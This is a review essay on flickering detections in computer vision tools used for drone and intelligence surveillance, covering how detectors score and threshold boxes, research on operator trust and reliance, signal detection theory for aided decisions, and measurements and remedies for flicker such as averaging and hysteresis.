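# Unstable Detections, Uncertainty Displays and Operator Trust in Computer Vision Tools

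## What the operator sees and what trust means

Computer vision tools are programs that find objects in photographs and video and mark them for a person to review. In surveillance and intelligence work, the marks are usually boxes with a label such as "person" or "vehicle", laid over footage from a drone, an aircraft, a satellite or a fixed camera. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use these tools because they collect far more footage than their staff can watch. The tools make mistakes, and in video their marks often flicker, meaning that a box appears, vanishes or changes label from one frame to the next although the object has not changed. The operator, the person using the tool's output, has to judge how far to believe it. An operator whose job is to interpret imagery or intelligence is usually called an analyst. Designers have tried to help by showing how uncertain each mark is or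 by telling operators how often the tool is right, and researchers have tested whether either helps.

An analyst is watching drone video of a farm track. A box labeled "vehicle" appears around a dark shape under some trees, disappears after half a second, comes back, and disappears again, although the shape has not moved. The analyst has to decide whether a vehicle is parked there and, if unsure, whether to ask for a closer look, which takes the camera off something else. The blinking also gives the analyst reason to doubt the rest of the footage, because if a box can vanish from a shape that is still in view, a stretch of road with no boxes may not be empty.

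### From frame to screen

Video is a series of still pictures, often 25 or 30 a second. The documentation for Intel's *Uncrewed Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Blueprint* describes a typical setup, in which software runs an object detector on a live camera stream or a recorded file, draws boxes on the frames and sends out the annotated video for people to watch.

The detector proposes many candidate boxes in each frame. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes how one common kind of detector scores them. For each box, the network produces an objectness score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the box is to contain any object, and a probability for each kind of object it can recognise. The label is the kind with the highest probability. The confidence score is that probability multiplied by the objectness score, so a box with an objectness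 of 0.8 and a probability of 0.7 for "vehicle" gets 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

A detector usually draws several overlapping boxes around one object. *From classical techniques to convolution-based models* (2024) describes a clean-up step, called non-maximum suppression, that keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the ones that overlap it. The software then hides every detection that scores below a threshold.

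With the threshold at 0.5, the analyst's box appears because its score is 0.56. But a detector of this kind scores each frame independently, and a little blur or a change of light may lower the score to 0.48 in the next frame. The box then disappears, although the picture looks almost the same to a human. *COVTrack++* (2026), a paper on following objects through video, describes objects that "flicker in and out of existence" for this reason.

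Many systems put a tracker between the detector and the screen to link detections in successive frames into one continuing object. Some trackers don't show a new object until the detector has found it in several frames, which filters out one-frame errors but can also lengthen a gap. *Albireo* (2026), which concerns video detection on small computers, describes how a tracker deletes an established object after the detector misses it in a single frame. When the detector finds the object again, the tracker treats it as new and waits for more detections before showing it, so the object is missing from the screen for several frames instead of one.

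When the analyst's box vanishes, the vehicle may have gone, the score may have dropped from 0.56 to 0.48, or the tracker may still be counting frames. These cases look identical on the screen.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the drone passes over ten vehicles. The tool draws boxes around eight of them, and also around a shed roof, two hay bales and a shadow. That makes two misses and four false alarms. Precision, the share of detections that are correct, is 8 out of 12, or 67%. Recall, the share of real objects that the tool detects, is 8 out of 10, or 80%.

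A box rarely fits its object exactly, so researchers need a rule for what counts as correct. *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (2023) uses a common rule that the label must be right and the tool's box must overlap the true box by at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. If several boxes meet this test for one object, only the highest-scoring box counts as correct.

Lowering the threshold raises recall and reduces precision, as *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022) notes. In the example, a lower threshold might detect a ninth vehicle but add five more false boxes. Recall would rise to 90% and precision would fall to 50% (9 of 18 boxes). Precision also falls when the objects are rare, even if the detector stays the same.

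Whether precision or recall matters more depends on the job. *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)* (Dorton and Stanley, 2024) draws on 67 incidents in which people gained or lost trust in AI, taken from its own interviews, earlier publications and a public database. Some intelligence users came to trust a tool with poor precision because they feared missing a real threat. One of them, who had far more data than anyone could go through by hand, said, "I had nothing to lose by using the tool." That reasoning holds as long as a false alarm takes no more than a glance to dismiss.

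### Reliability, confidence and stability

Reliability is how often a tool is right over many cases, and precision and recall are two ways to measure it. Confidence is the score the tool gives a single detection, like the 0.56 on the analyst's box in one frame. The two can differ. A tool might be right nine times out of ten and still give every detection 0.6, or it might give 0.95 to a set of boxes when half of them are wrong.

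An operator can read a score as a probability only if detections with that score are correct at the rate it states. For example, of a hundred boxes with a score of 0.7, seventy should be correct. *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* writes this condition as P(τ = 1 | s = sᵢ) = sᵢ, where s is the score and τ = 1 means that the detection is correct. The multiplication that produces the score does not guarantee that the condition holds.

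Stability, a separate property, is whether the output stays the same while the scene does. Tests on still pictures cannot measure it, so *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of traffic-sign recognition in vehicles, follows each physical sign through the video and counts how often its label changes from one observation to the next. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) found that 16% to 29% of pixels in drone video changed label between sampled frames, depending on the method, though camera movement accounted for part of that.

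A steady box can still be wrong, as when a tool marks a vehicle-shaped rock as a vehicle for a full minute with a score of 0.9. If a box blinks but appears on a real truck in 180 of 300 frames, the tool has found the truck and raised no false alarm. Blinking often means that the score is hovering near the threshold, which somebody chose. A lower threshold would keep the same box on screen without improving the evidence for a truck.

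Some users value consistency even in a weak tool. One person in Dorton and Stanley's collection had gained confidence because "the algorithm consistently gives results that are imperfect". Familiar, recurring faults at least gave users a way to test whether the software was working properly.

### Trust and reliance

Most researchers in this field use the definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which is the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The analyst with the blinking box faces both conditions, because they do not know whether a vehicle is there and will have to answer for the report.

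Reliance is the operator's behaviour in response to the tool's output. It includes acting when the tool flags something, which researchers often call compliance, and not looking further when it flags nothing. An operator can't easily rely on silence, because a working tool that has found nothing looks the same as a broken one. Dorton and Stanley describe users who thought a watch-keeping tool was broken because it produced nothing until it found its target. They later used it extensively, and one said that indicators showing it was operating had made the quiet periods less worrying. Users of another system protested when a redesign removed the raw sensor data from the display, which they had been using to spot things the software had missed. The developers put the data back.

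The aim is calibrated reliance, which means following the tool when it is likely to be right and overriding it when it is likely to be wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, defines two failures: over-reliance, which is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. A box labelled "vehicle" therefore has four possible outcomes, because the label can be right or wrong and the operator can accept or reject it.

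| | Operator accepts the detection | Operator rejects the detection |
|---|---|---|
| **A vehicle is there** | Appropriate: the vehicle goes into the report | Under-reliance: a real vehicle goes unreported |
| **No vehicle is there** | Over-reliance: a false report goes out | Appropriate: the false alarm stops with the operator |

An operator who accepts all twelve boxes in the earlier count over-relies four times and never under-relies, while one who ignores the tool never over-relies but rejects eight good detections. Recording only how often people agree with a tool therefore doesn't show whether they use it well. The table classifies decisions in hindsight, so rejecting a blurred box with a score of 0.3 may be sensible and still count as under-reliance if the vehicle turns out to be real. For this reason, calibrated reliance is defined by what was likely when the operator decided.

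Dorton and Harper's *Trustable AI* (2021) describes a case of too much trust in software aboard an American aircraft carrier. The software classified tracks of ships and aircraft, so it was not a vision tool. It labelled each track as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. A junior watchstander who did not know this reported a dangerous aerial threat that could not have been in the area. The ship nearly went to battle stations, and the watch section needed almost half the deployment to regain the responsible officer's trust.

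Too little trust is harder to identify than too much. According to Lawfare, special operators disconnected the early software of Project Maven, the US military's programme for analysing drone video with AI. The software's detections were wrong more than half the time, so the decision was understandable. Yet during one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

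Lee and See also distinguish several aspects of how well trust fits capability. Calibration is whether the level of trust matches what the tool can do. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes; an analyst who trusts a tool that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Temporal specificity is whether trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment, for instance as the drone passes from open desert to a crowded town. Functional specificity is whether the operator judges each of the tool's functions separately. For example, signals-intelligence users in Dorton and Stanley's collection used a tool to detect that something was there but not to identify what it was.

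### Why ratings and use come apart

Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". On their account, beliefs about a tool shape trust, trust shapes what people intend to do, and circumstances then determine how far they act on that intention. An operator may trust a tool but have no time to switch it on, or doubt it but rely on it because the workload leaves no choice. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a non-military interview study, found that some students relied heavily on AI despite being sceptical of its competence, for reasons such as "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

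Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found that people's reported trust in an automated aid diverged from their use of it in a controlled experiment. The 80 online participants judged whether an image held more blue or more orange squares, then saw the aid's recommendation and could change their answer. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants rated their trust on a sliding scale every ten trials, and these ratings did not detectably change in either group. The tendency to switch to the aid's answer rose in the group whose aid improved and fell in the other, but the effect was small. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, although the difference between them was.

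Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence and found that the correlation between them across people was on average "quite low". *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* is a little more favourable to trust ratings, describing the correlation between trust and reliance as generally positive but widely varying in strength. Some of this variation may arise because researchers measure trust in different ways, including questionnaires, behaviour and bodily signals (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021, *Measurement of Trust in Automation*).

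An uncertainty display that raises trust ratings may not improve decisions, and may worsen them if operators put the extra trust in wrong detections. Most of the direct evidence on appropriate reliance comes from people unlike intelligence analysts, because 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

### Surveillance and intelligence work

In much surveillance the object of interest is absent nearly all the time, and people searching for rare things miss a larger share of them. The best evidence comes from other settings. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, cutting the frequency of targets from 50% to 1% raised misses from 7% to 30%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and cites studies that found it even in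 trained radiologists and American airport security officers. Targets in cancer screening and baggage checks turn up well under 1% of the time, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). An analyst scanning hours of empty road faces a similar task, which is a good reason to want a tool that marks possible targets.

Operators also work long shifts. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that before the US military began using AI for this task, a team of analysts working 24 hours a day could exploit only a fraction of one drone's sensor data. Over a long shift, even a modest rate of false or flickering boxes adds up to many interruptions.

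Mistakes in either direction can kill. In an interview carried by Texas Public Radio (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson described a farmer crossing a field shortly before a planned American strike. The AI spotted the farmer very quickly, but the people watching took about 40 seconds. They called off the strike in time.

Some operators seldom learn whether a detection was correct. A baggage screener can open the bag, but an analyst who reports a vehicle under trees may never learn whether there was one. Even within a team, the record can be unclear. Dorton and Stanley describe users who lost trust because they could not tell whether the tool had missed something or had flagged it and a colleague had dismissed it. Judgements about whole programmes also come slowly. Project Maven had spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, and in November 2026 *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian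 Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that its introduction had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Holland and colleagues suspected that a lack of feedback had kept even their participants, who worked with blue and orange squares, from judging how well they were doing. Operators without such feedback have to rely largely on what the screen shows, where they can easily see whether a box holds still.

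## What theory says about using an imperfect detector

An operator who wants to follow a tool when it is likely to be right needs a way to combine its output with their own view of the footage. Signal detection theory, a mathematical treatment of uncertain decisions dating from the 1940s, provides a rule for this. Researchers compare real operators with the ideal operator that the rule describes.

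### Sensitivity and cutoffs

Suppose an analyst must decide whether each of many short clips contains a target, such as a vehicle. The theory treats the analyst's impression of a clip as a single number, the strength of the evidence for a target. Clips with targets tend to give higher numbers than empty ones, but the ranges overlap because some hay bales look like vehicles and some vehicles are mostly hidden. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, the analyst cannot tell clips with targets from empty ones.

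The cutoff is the strength of evidence above which the analyst reports a target. With a d′ of 2 and a cutoff halfway between the two averages, an analyst would catch 84% of targets and wrongly report a target in 16% of empty clips. Raising the cutoff leaves d′ unchanged but reduces false reports and increases misses, much as raising a detector's threshold does.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 clips contain a target, and that a tool flags 90% of the targets and 10% of the other clips. The tool raises 90 correct flags and 990 false ones, so its precision is 90 out of 1,080, or 8.3%. Of the 8,920 clips it does not flag, only 10 contain a target. These rates are roughly in line with those of explosives detectors for cabin baggage, which find 75% to 90% of targets with false alarm rates of 6% to 20%, according to *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz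 and colleagues, 2025).

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the formula for the best cutoff:

β* = (1 − p)/p × U

Here p is the probability that a target is present, and U is the cost of a false report divided by the cost of a miss. The cutoff β* is a likelihood ratio. The analyst should report a target only if the clip's appearance is at least β* times as likely with a target as without one. An analyst without the tool faces 99 empty clips for every target, so if the two errors are equally costly (U = 1), the ideal cutoff is 99.

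The tool's output changes those odds. Among flagged clips, 990 are empty and 90 contain targets, so the ideal cutoff drops to 11. Among unflagged clips, 8,910 are empty and 10 contain targets, so the cutoff rises to 891. The ideal analyst therefore uses two cutoffs and needs much weaker evidence of a target when the tool has flagged the clip.

The gap between the two cutoffs measures how much weight the analyst gives the tool. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) points out that someone who uses the same cutoff in both cases is ignoring the tool. In the example, the higher cutoff should be 81 times the lower one. This ratio depends only on the tool's error rates. The tool is nine times as likely to flag a clip with a target as one without, and nine times as likely to leave a clip unflagged when it has no target as when it has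 one, so the ratio is 9 × 9 = 81. Rarer targets or more serious misses would change both cutoffs but not the ratio.

### Why an ideal operator may ignore most flags

The formulas in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to an experiment on diagnostic aids, can be used to calculate how an ideal analyst with a d′ of 2 would handle the 1,080 flags. If misses and false reports are equally bad, the analyst would accept about 52 flags, or 5%, and 38 of those would be right. The analyst would make about 76 errors of either kind over the 10,000 clips, compared with 95 without the tool. Accepting every flag would produce 1,000 errors, nearly all of them false reports.

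Misses and false alarms are seldom equally serious in surveillance, where overlooking a vehicle may matter far more than reporting one that isn't there. The table repeats the calculation with misses weighted more heavily.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false report | Cutoff without the tool | Cutoff after a flag | Cutoff after silence | Flags accepted, of 1,080 | Real targets among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
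| Equal | 99 | 11 | 891 | 52 | 38 |
| 10 times | 9.9 | 1.1 | 89.1 | 221 | 75 |
| 100 times | 0.99 | 0.11 | 8.91 | 624 | 88 |

Even when a miss is ten times as bad as a false report, the ideal analyst dismisses four flags in five. When a miss is a hundred times as bad, the analyst accepts more than half of the flags and also reports about 166 of the clips the tool did not flag, to catch roughly five of the ten targets the tool missed. The share of flags accepted rises from 5% to 58% as misses become more serious, although the analyst gives the tool the same weight throughout.

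A low acceptance rate on its own is therefore poor evidence of distrust or misuse. Huegli and colleagues, like many researchers, measure compliance as the share of flagged cases in which the operator reports a target, whether or not the flag is right. In the first row of the table, an analyst who uses the tool perfectly would score 5%. One who ignored the tool would still be counted as accepting about nine flags, because they would have spotted those targets unaided. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) warns that researchers cannot infer reliance from such cases, because the person's own first judgement already matched the advice. To call a 5% acceptance rate under-reliance, a researcher would have to know the tool's error rates, how serious each kind of error is, and what the analyst would have decided alone.

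The number of targets found also depends on which flags the analyst accepts. If two analysts each accept 52 flags, the one who chooses by the ideal rule finds 38 targets and the one who chooses at random finds about four. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates this loss from the loss due to following a tool too often or too seldom. It compares each person with a simulated rational decision-maker who follows the AI equally often, but in the cases where that should help most. Any shortfall against that benchmark comes from picking the wrong cases.

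In practice, operators tend to give good tools too little weight. Douer and Meyer had 60 students judge whether each rectangle came from a batch of longer or shorter ones, with a red or green light from a classification system to help them. Students with a d′ of 1, working with a system whose d′ was 2.3, should have set their two cutoffs 3.9 standard deviations apart, but set them only 2.0 apart. Their d′ with the system's help was 2.0, lower than the system's own 2.3, so they would have done better to follow the light and ignore the rectangle. Students with a d′ of 2.3 gave a weak system almost exactly the right weight.

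*Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, found a similar pattern. Performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when help was worth most. Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, found that people came closer to the ideal as the aid became less reliable, but only because the best use of a very poor aid is to ignore it. Even so, Meyer and Kuchar describe experiments in which participants kept responding to warnings that had no connection with the truth.

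### Flags and silence

*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) raised the possibility that compliance with warnings and reliance on their absence are separate dimensions of trust. Meyer developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

In theory, false alarms and misses should have different effects on how an analyst responds to flags and to silence. If the tool in the example flagged 20% of empty clips instead of 10%, the ideal cutoff after a flag would double from 11 to 22, while the cutoff after silence would fall only from 891 to 792. If it instead missed 20 targets rather than 10, the cutoff after silence would halve to about 446, while the cutoff after a flag would barely change, from 11 to 12. More false alarms should therefore make an analyst slower to believe flags but still willing to trust silence, while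 more misses should lead the analyst to check more unflagged footage, even though that leaves less time for other work, and still act promptly on flags.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students who used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. Some had a spoken alarm that never missed a failure but also went off on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. Others had an alarm that never went off falsely but missed 32 of 40 failures. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

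Misses had the effect the theory predicts. Participants with the miss-prone alarm responded to it in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with a perfect alarm (0.41 seconds). False alarms slowed responses to genuine alarms to 1.69 seconds, as expected, but they also worsened joystick control while the alarm was silent. Participants apparently checked the gauge during these silences, even though silence from this alarm always meant that the gauge was fine.

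In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler found the same lopsided effect with aids that made both kinds of error. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red or green cue. When 95% of red cues were right, students also gave weight to green ones. When only 75% were right, they gave green cues no detectable weight, although 90% of green cues were right in both conditions. Changing the accuracy of green cues had no detectable effect on how students treated red ones.

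A common explanation is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, and so conclude that the whole system is bad. That fits Dixon and colleagues' alarm better than the blurred digits, where both cues were visible and students learned after every trial whether they had been right. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of causing a miss than a false alarm, and so stop relying on the system's silence once anything lowers their confidence in it.

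Other results are closer to the theory. In simulated baggage screening with an aid that was 95% reliable, Bartlett found no sign that false alarms hurt performance more than misses did. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots watch for approaching aircraft while doing a task similar to flying. When a lower alert threshold produced more false alerts and fewer misses, pilots complied less but did better at the flying task. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) gave 68 people a collision-avoidance aid for drones that was prone to either false alarms or misses. According to a summary by Omnicuris, people complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on silence from the aid prone to false alarms.

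These last two experiments compared one faulty aid with another, so they don't show whether false alarms make people rely somewhat less on an aid's silence. Any such effect probably depends on the share of flags that are wrong. That share was 44% for Dixon and colleagues' alarm and 25% in the condition where students disregarded the green cues. In the worked example it is 92%, and an analyst could easily stop trusting the detector's silence even though it is right 99.9% of the time.

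### Graded flags

A yes-or-no flag discards information, because the analyst sees the same flag whether the detector's score is barely above the threshold or far above it. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed an alternative called the likelihood alarm, which indicates how likely the event is to be real. They tested it on people who were tracking a target and monitoring a display of four numbers, and concluded that it could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their load.

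Suppose the tool in the example had a second, stricter threshold that only 1% of empty clips pass. If its scores follow bell curves, the 1,080 flags would split into about 158 strong ones, of which 37% are right, and 922 weak ones, of which 3% are right. If misses and false reports are equally bad, the ideal cutoff would be 1.7 after a strong flag and 29 after a weak one, instead of 11 after both. With the same detector, the analyst with a d′ of 2 would then find about 53 targets instead of 38, with about 14 false reports either way.

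Meyer and Kuchar quantify the loss from limiting a tool's output to yes or no. When the person and the tool each have a d′ of 1, their best possible combined d′ is about 1.3 with that output, compared with 1.41 if the tool provides its full evidence.

Dividing alarms into more confidence levels helps only when it changes what the operator should do. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, used a simulated detector that raised 68 alarms, of which 43% were right. If the operator has no other evidence, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the operator should ignore every alarm and miss about 29 real events. Splitting the alarms into 16 that are right 88% of the time and 52 that are right 29% of the time cuts the errors to about 17, because the operator can act on the first group and ignore the second. Splitting the 52 again,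 into 18 that are right half the time and 34 that are right 18% of the time, leaves the total at 17. This second split would help if misses were twice as bad as false alarms, because the operator should then also act on the 50% group. In practice, people do not always benefit from extra levels. Wickens and Colcombe's pilots did no better with three alert levels than with two.

### Where the model fits badly

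The ideal operator knows the tool's error rates and how common targets are, but analysts who get little feedback may know neither. If one clip in 1,000 held a target instead of one in 100, the cutoff after a flag should rise from 11 to 111, and an analyst still using 11 would send out far too many false reports.

The standard calculation also assumes that, for any given clip, the tool's errors are unrelated to the analyst's. But both use the same pixels, and both may mistake a hay bale for a truck. A flag then changes the odds by less than the factor of nine used above. Meyer and Kuchar say their estimates of what an aid can contribute are probably too high for this reason.

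The calculation also leaves out effort. It assumes an ideal analyst who studies all 10,000 clips with equal care, whereas a real one may look harder at flagged clips and skip the rest. Skipping the 8,920 unflagged clips would reduce viewing by 89% but miss ten targets, which may be acceptable for a team that cannot watch everything. Meyer and Kuchar accept that even a fairly insensitive aid can be worth having if it saves work. They also assume that an error is equally bad for the operator whether or not the aid gave a warning. An analyst who expects more blame for dismissing a correct flag than for overlooking an unflagged vehicle has a reason to accept more flags than the formula recommends.

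The model is harder to apply to video because it treats each decision as a separate event, while successive frames are nearly the same picture. A bale that the detector mistakes for a target in one frame will probably be mistaken for one in the next, so three flags in a row may be little more evidence than one. If every frame were independent evidence, each flag would multiply the odds of a target by nine, and three in a row would raise the probability from 1% to 88%. Each frame without a flag would divide the odds by nine, so a box that flickered on for half the frames would leave the probability unchanged.

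## Measurements of flicker and of its remedies

### Why detections flicker

A detection usually flickers because of a small difference between frames, since an ordinary detector gives the same answer for identical pictures. The difference may be blur or a change of light, as with the analyst's box, or a branch covering part of the vehicle. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, gathered 3,139 sets of video frames that human reviewers had checked for similarity. The natural variation within these sets lowered the accuracy of three detectors by a median of 14 points out of 100.

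Scores vary even when nothing in the scene moves. Paul, Rao and colleagues (2022), in *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating*, pointed a security camera at model people and cars and counted how many a detector found in each frame. The largest change from one frame to the next was 17.4% of the objects present. Taking frames straight from the camera, without video compression, reduced this to 13.0%. Removing the flicker of fluorescent lamps, which is too fast for most people to notice, reduced it to 8.7%. The researchers attribute much of the remaining change to the camera, which keeps adjusting its exposure to make the video pleasant to watch. In another comparison, limiting the exposure time to 1/120 of a second instead of 1/4 cut the largest change from 13.0% to 8.7%.

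These small changes become visible when a score is near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and a parked vehicle scores 0.55, 0.48, 0.56, 0.47 and 0.54 in five successive frames.

| Frame | Score | Box without averaging | Running average | Box with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | On | 0.550 | On |
| 2 | 0.48 | Off | 0.515 | On |
| 3 | 0.56 | On | 0.538 | On |
| 4 | 0.47 | Off | 0.504 | On |
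| 5 | 0.54 | On | 0.522 | On |

The score never moves by more than 0.09, but the box switches on or off four times. The running average gives equal weight to each new score and to the average so far. This average stays above 0.50, so a box based on it stays on.

Current detectors still often lose objects. *Albireo* tested three of them on dashboard-camera video of traffic at five frames a second. In 56% to 61% of the frames they processed, the detectors missed at least one object that the software was already tracking and had recently detected with a score of 0.5 or more. Other vehicles may have hidden some of those objects.

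### Four kinds of instability

An unstable detection can go wrong in several ways, and each needs its own measure.

| Kind | What the operator sees | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Blinking | A box comes and goes on an object that is still in view | Number of switches divided by the number of steps between frames |
| Label switching | The box stays but its label changes | Share of successive observations in which the label changes |
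| Jitter | The box shifts or changes size around the object | Spread of the box's position, size and shape relative to the true box |
| Broken track | The box comes back with a new identity number | Identity numbers assigned per real object |

Zhang and Wang (2016), in *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking*, measure blinking by what they call fragment error:

E = (1/N) × Σ fₖ/(tₖ − 1)

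Here N is the number of real objects, tₖ is the number of frames in which object k is present, and fₖ is how many times its detection switches on or off. The vehicle in the example switches four times in five frames, so its error is 4/(5 − 1) = 1, the worst possible value. An object that the detector never finds scores 0, the same as one it always finds, so the measure makes sense only alongside recall.

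The measure for label switching is the one *Beyond Benchmarks* uses for traffic signs. In wildlife footage from *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026), software at first labelled a rabbit as a swan and a cat, and changed its label for a single deer between horse, roe deer, fallow deer and red deer. Label changes are harder to measure when the camera moves, because the same pixel may show a different object in the next frame. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* corrected for this in five drone scenes by matching points between frames, using the camera's position and the distance to each surface. The share of points that changed label fell only from 30% to 26%, so camera movement explained little of the instability.

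Zhang and Wang measure jitter by how much the error in a box's position varies over time. They divide the horizontal error by the object's width and the vertical error by its height, then take the standard deviation of each. A box that always sits a little too far left on a truck has no jitter by this measure, although it is slightly inaccurate in every frame. They treat errors in the box's size and proportions the same way.

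A broken track matters to an analyst counting vehicles or following one. Paul and colleagues ran a tracker on a traffic video in which they counted 29 real tracks, and the software assigned 157 identity numbers, more than five per track. Anyone who took each number for a separate object would greatly overestimate the traffic.

Most of these measures require someone to mark the true position of every object in every frame, which is slow. *Rethinking Temporal Object Detection from Robotic Perspectives* (2019) avoids this by assuming that real objects move smoothly and do not repeatedly vanish and return. Its software links detections into tracks, then looks for gaps and rapid shaking. A surveillance team could apply this method to its own footage, but it would count an error when a car passed behind a tree, and it would give a steady false alarm a perfect score.

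### What accuracy scores leave out

Average precision, the usual summary of a detector's accuracy, combines precision and recall across all thresholds. It pools the detections from every frame and ignores the order of the frames. Suppose two detectors each find a truck in 150 of 300 frames, with the same scores and no false alarms. One detects it for the first half of the video and then loses it, while the other detects it in every second frame. They have the same recall and average precision, but the first switches between detecting and missing the truck once, and the second does so 299 times. An analyst would find the second far more distracting, though it would keep drawing attention to the truck.

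Zhang and Wang tested two detectors, each with eight ways of processing its output, on 16 videos of streets and traffic. Accuracy had a relatively low correlation with blinking and with both kinds of jitter, and no method was best for both accuracy and stability.

Accuracy scores can also mislead because the test images are too easy. *Beyond Benchmarks* tested three systems on a published set of night-time traffic-sign images and then on the full recordings they came from. The compilers of the set had discarded frames with severe glare or blur. On the full video, average precision fell by 20 to 30 points. The system that scored highest on the still images dropped from 94% to 66%, below one of the other two. An agency that chose a detector by its published score on still images might therefore pick the wrong one for video.

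### Averaging predictions over time

The running average in the five-frame example is a simple form of smoothing. In *Strategies to alleviate flickering*, Miller, Drumm and colleagues (2024) tested a more elaborate form at the US Air Force Institute of Technology. Their software gave each whole frame one action label, such as drumming, rowing or horse riding. It drew no boxes, so the results cover label switching but not blinking. The videos came from ten classes of UCF101, a public collection of 13,320 clips of human actions.

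Miller and colleagues replaced the last layer of the neural network with a Bayesian one. In an ordinary network, the numerical weights are fixed after training, whereas a Bayesian layer stores a range of plausible values for each weight and draws new values for each prediction. The software made 20 predictions for each frame and counted how many went to each action. Nearly all 20 agree when one action seems much more likely than the others, but they may split ten to ten when two actions seem equally likely.

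The software then combines the new counts with those from earlier frames:

Y(n) = aY(n − 1) + (1 − a)X(n)

X(n) holds the counts for the current frame, Y(n − 1) is the combined result from the previous frame, and a is the weight on the past. Suppose a is 0.25, the previous result was 19 for drumming and 1 for shaving, and the current frame has 10 for each. Drumming gets 0.25 × 19 + 0.75 × 10 = 12.25 and shaving gets 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 10 = 7.75, so the label stays on drumming. Each result feeds into the next, so old frames never drop out completely, but their influence shrinks by a factor of a at every step.

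In the best case, the number of label changes per frame fell by 67%. The ordinary network changed its label every 1.85 seconds on average, and the Bayesian network every 5.68 seconds. Accuracy rose slightly, from 74.97% to 75.17%. Making 20 predictions instead of one slowed the software by about six frames a second, and the Bayesian network also took more computing power to train.

The best result used a = 0.25. At this setting, the paper's equation gives the current frame 75% of the weight, but its text and table give 25%, which would mean much heavier smoothing. It is therefore unclear how much smoothing produced the 67% reduction. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the Bayesian layer from that of the averaging, because the ordinary network had neither.

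A second experiment suggests that averaging alone can remove much of the flicker. Miller and colleagues averaged an ordinary network's predictions over a fixed number of recent frames. Without averaging, the network gave five different labels to frames of one video of pizza tossing and was right in 77.6% of them. Averaging over 25 frames raised this to 92%, and averaging over 50 made every frame correct. But across 275 videos, averaging did not improve overall accuracy, which was 67.3% without averaging, 67.3% with 30 frames and 66.9% with 120. Where the network was wrong most of the time, averaging removed its occasional correct answers.

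Miller and colleagues state that flicker "causes a loss of trust and confidence", but did not test this on users. Zhang and Wang, and Paul and colleagues, also measured only software output. Their results show how to make detections steadier, but experiments with people are needed to learn how inconsistent output affects trust.

### Locking labels and rescuing lost boxes

Hysteresis, unlike averaging, requires stronger evidence to change the display than to leave it as it is. In its simplest form, a box appears when the score passes 0.50 and disappears only when it drops below 0.40. With these thresholds, the vehicle in the five-frame example would keep its box throughout.

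*Beyond Benchmarks* applies hysteresis to labels. The software keeps the last five predictions for each sign and locks a label once it has appeared at least three times with a high enough average confidence. It then switches only if another label also appears at least three times and exceeds the locked label's average confidence by a set margin. With this rule, labels changed in 0.69% of successive observations, compared with 2.23% for voting without locking. Accuracy was 75%, compared with 65% both for voting without locking and for using no memory of earlier frames. The procedure added only 0.07 milliseconds per processed frame.

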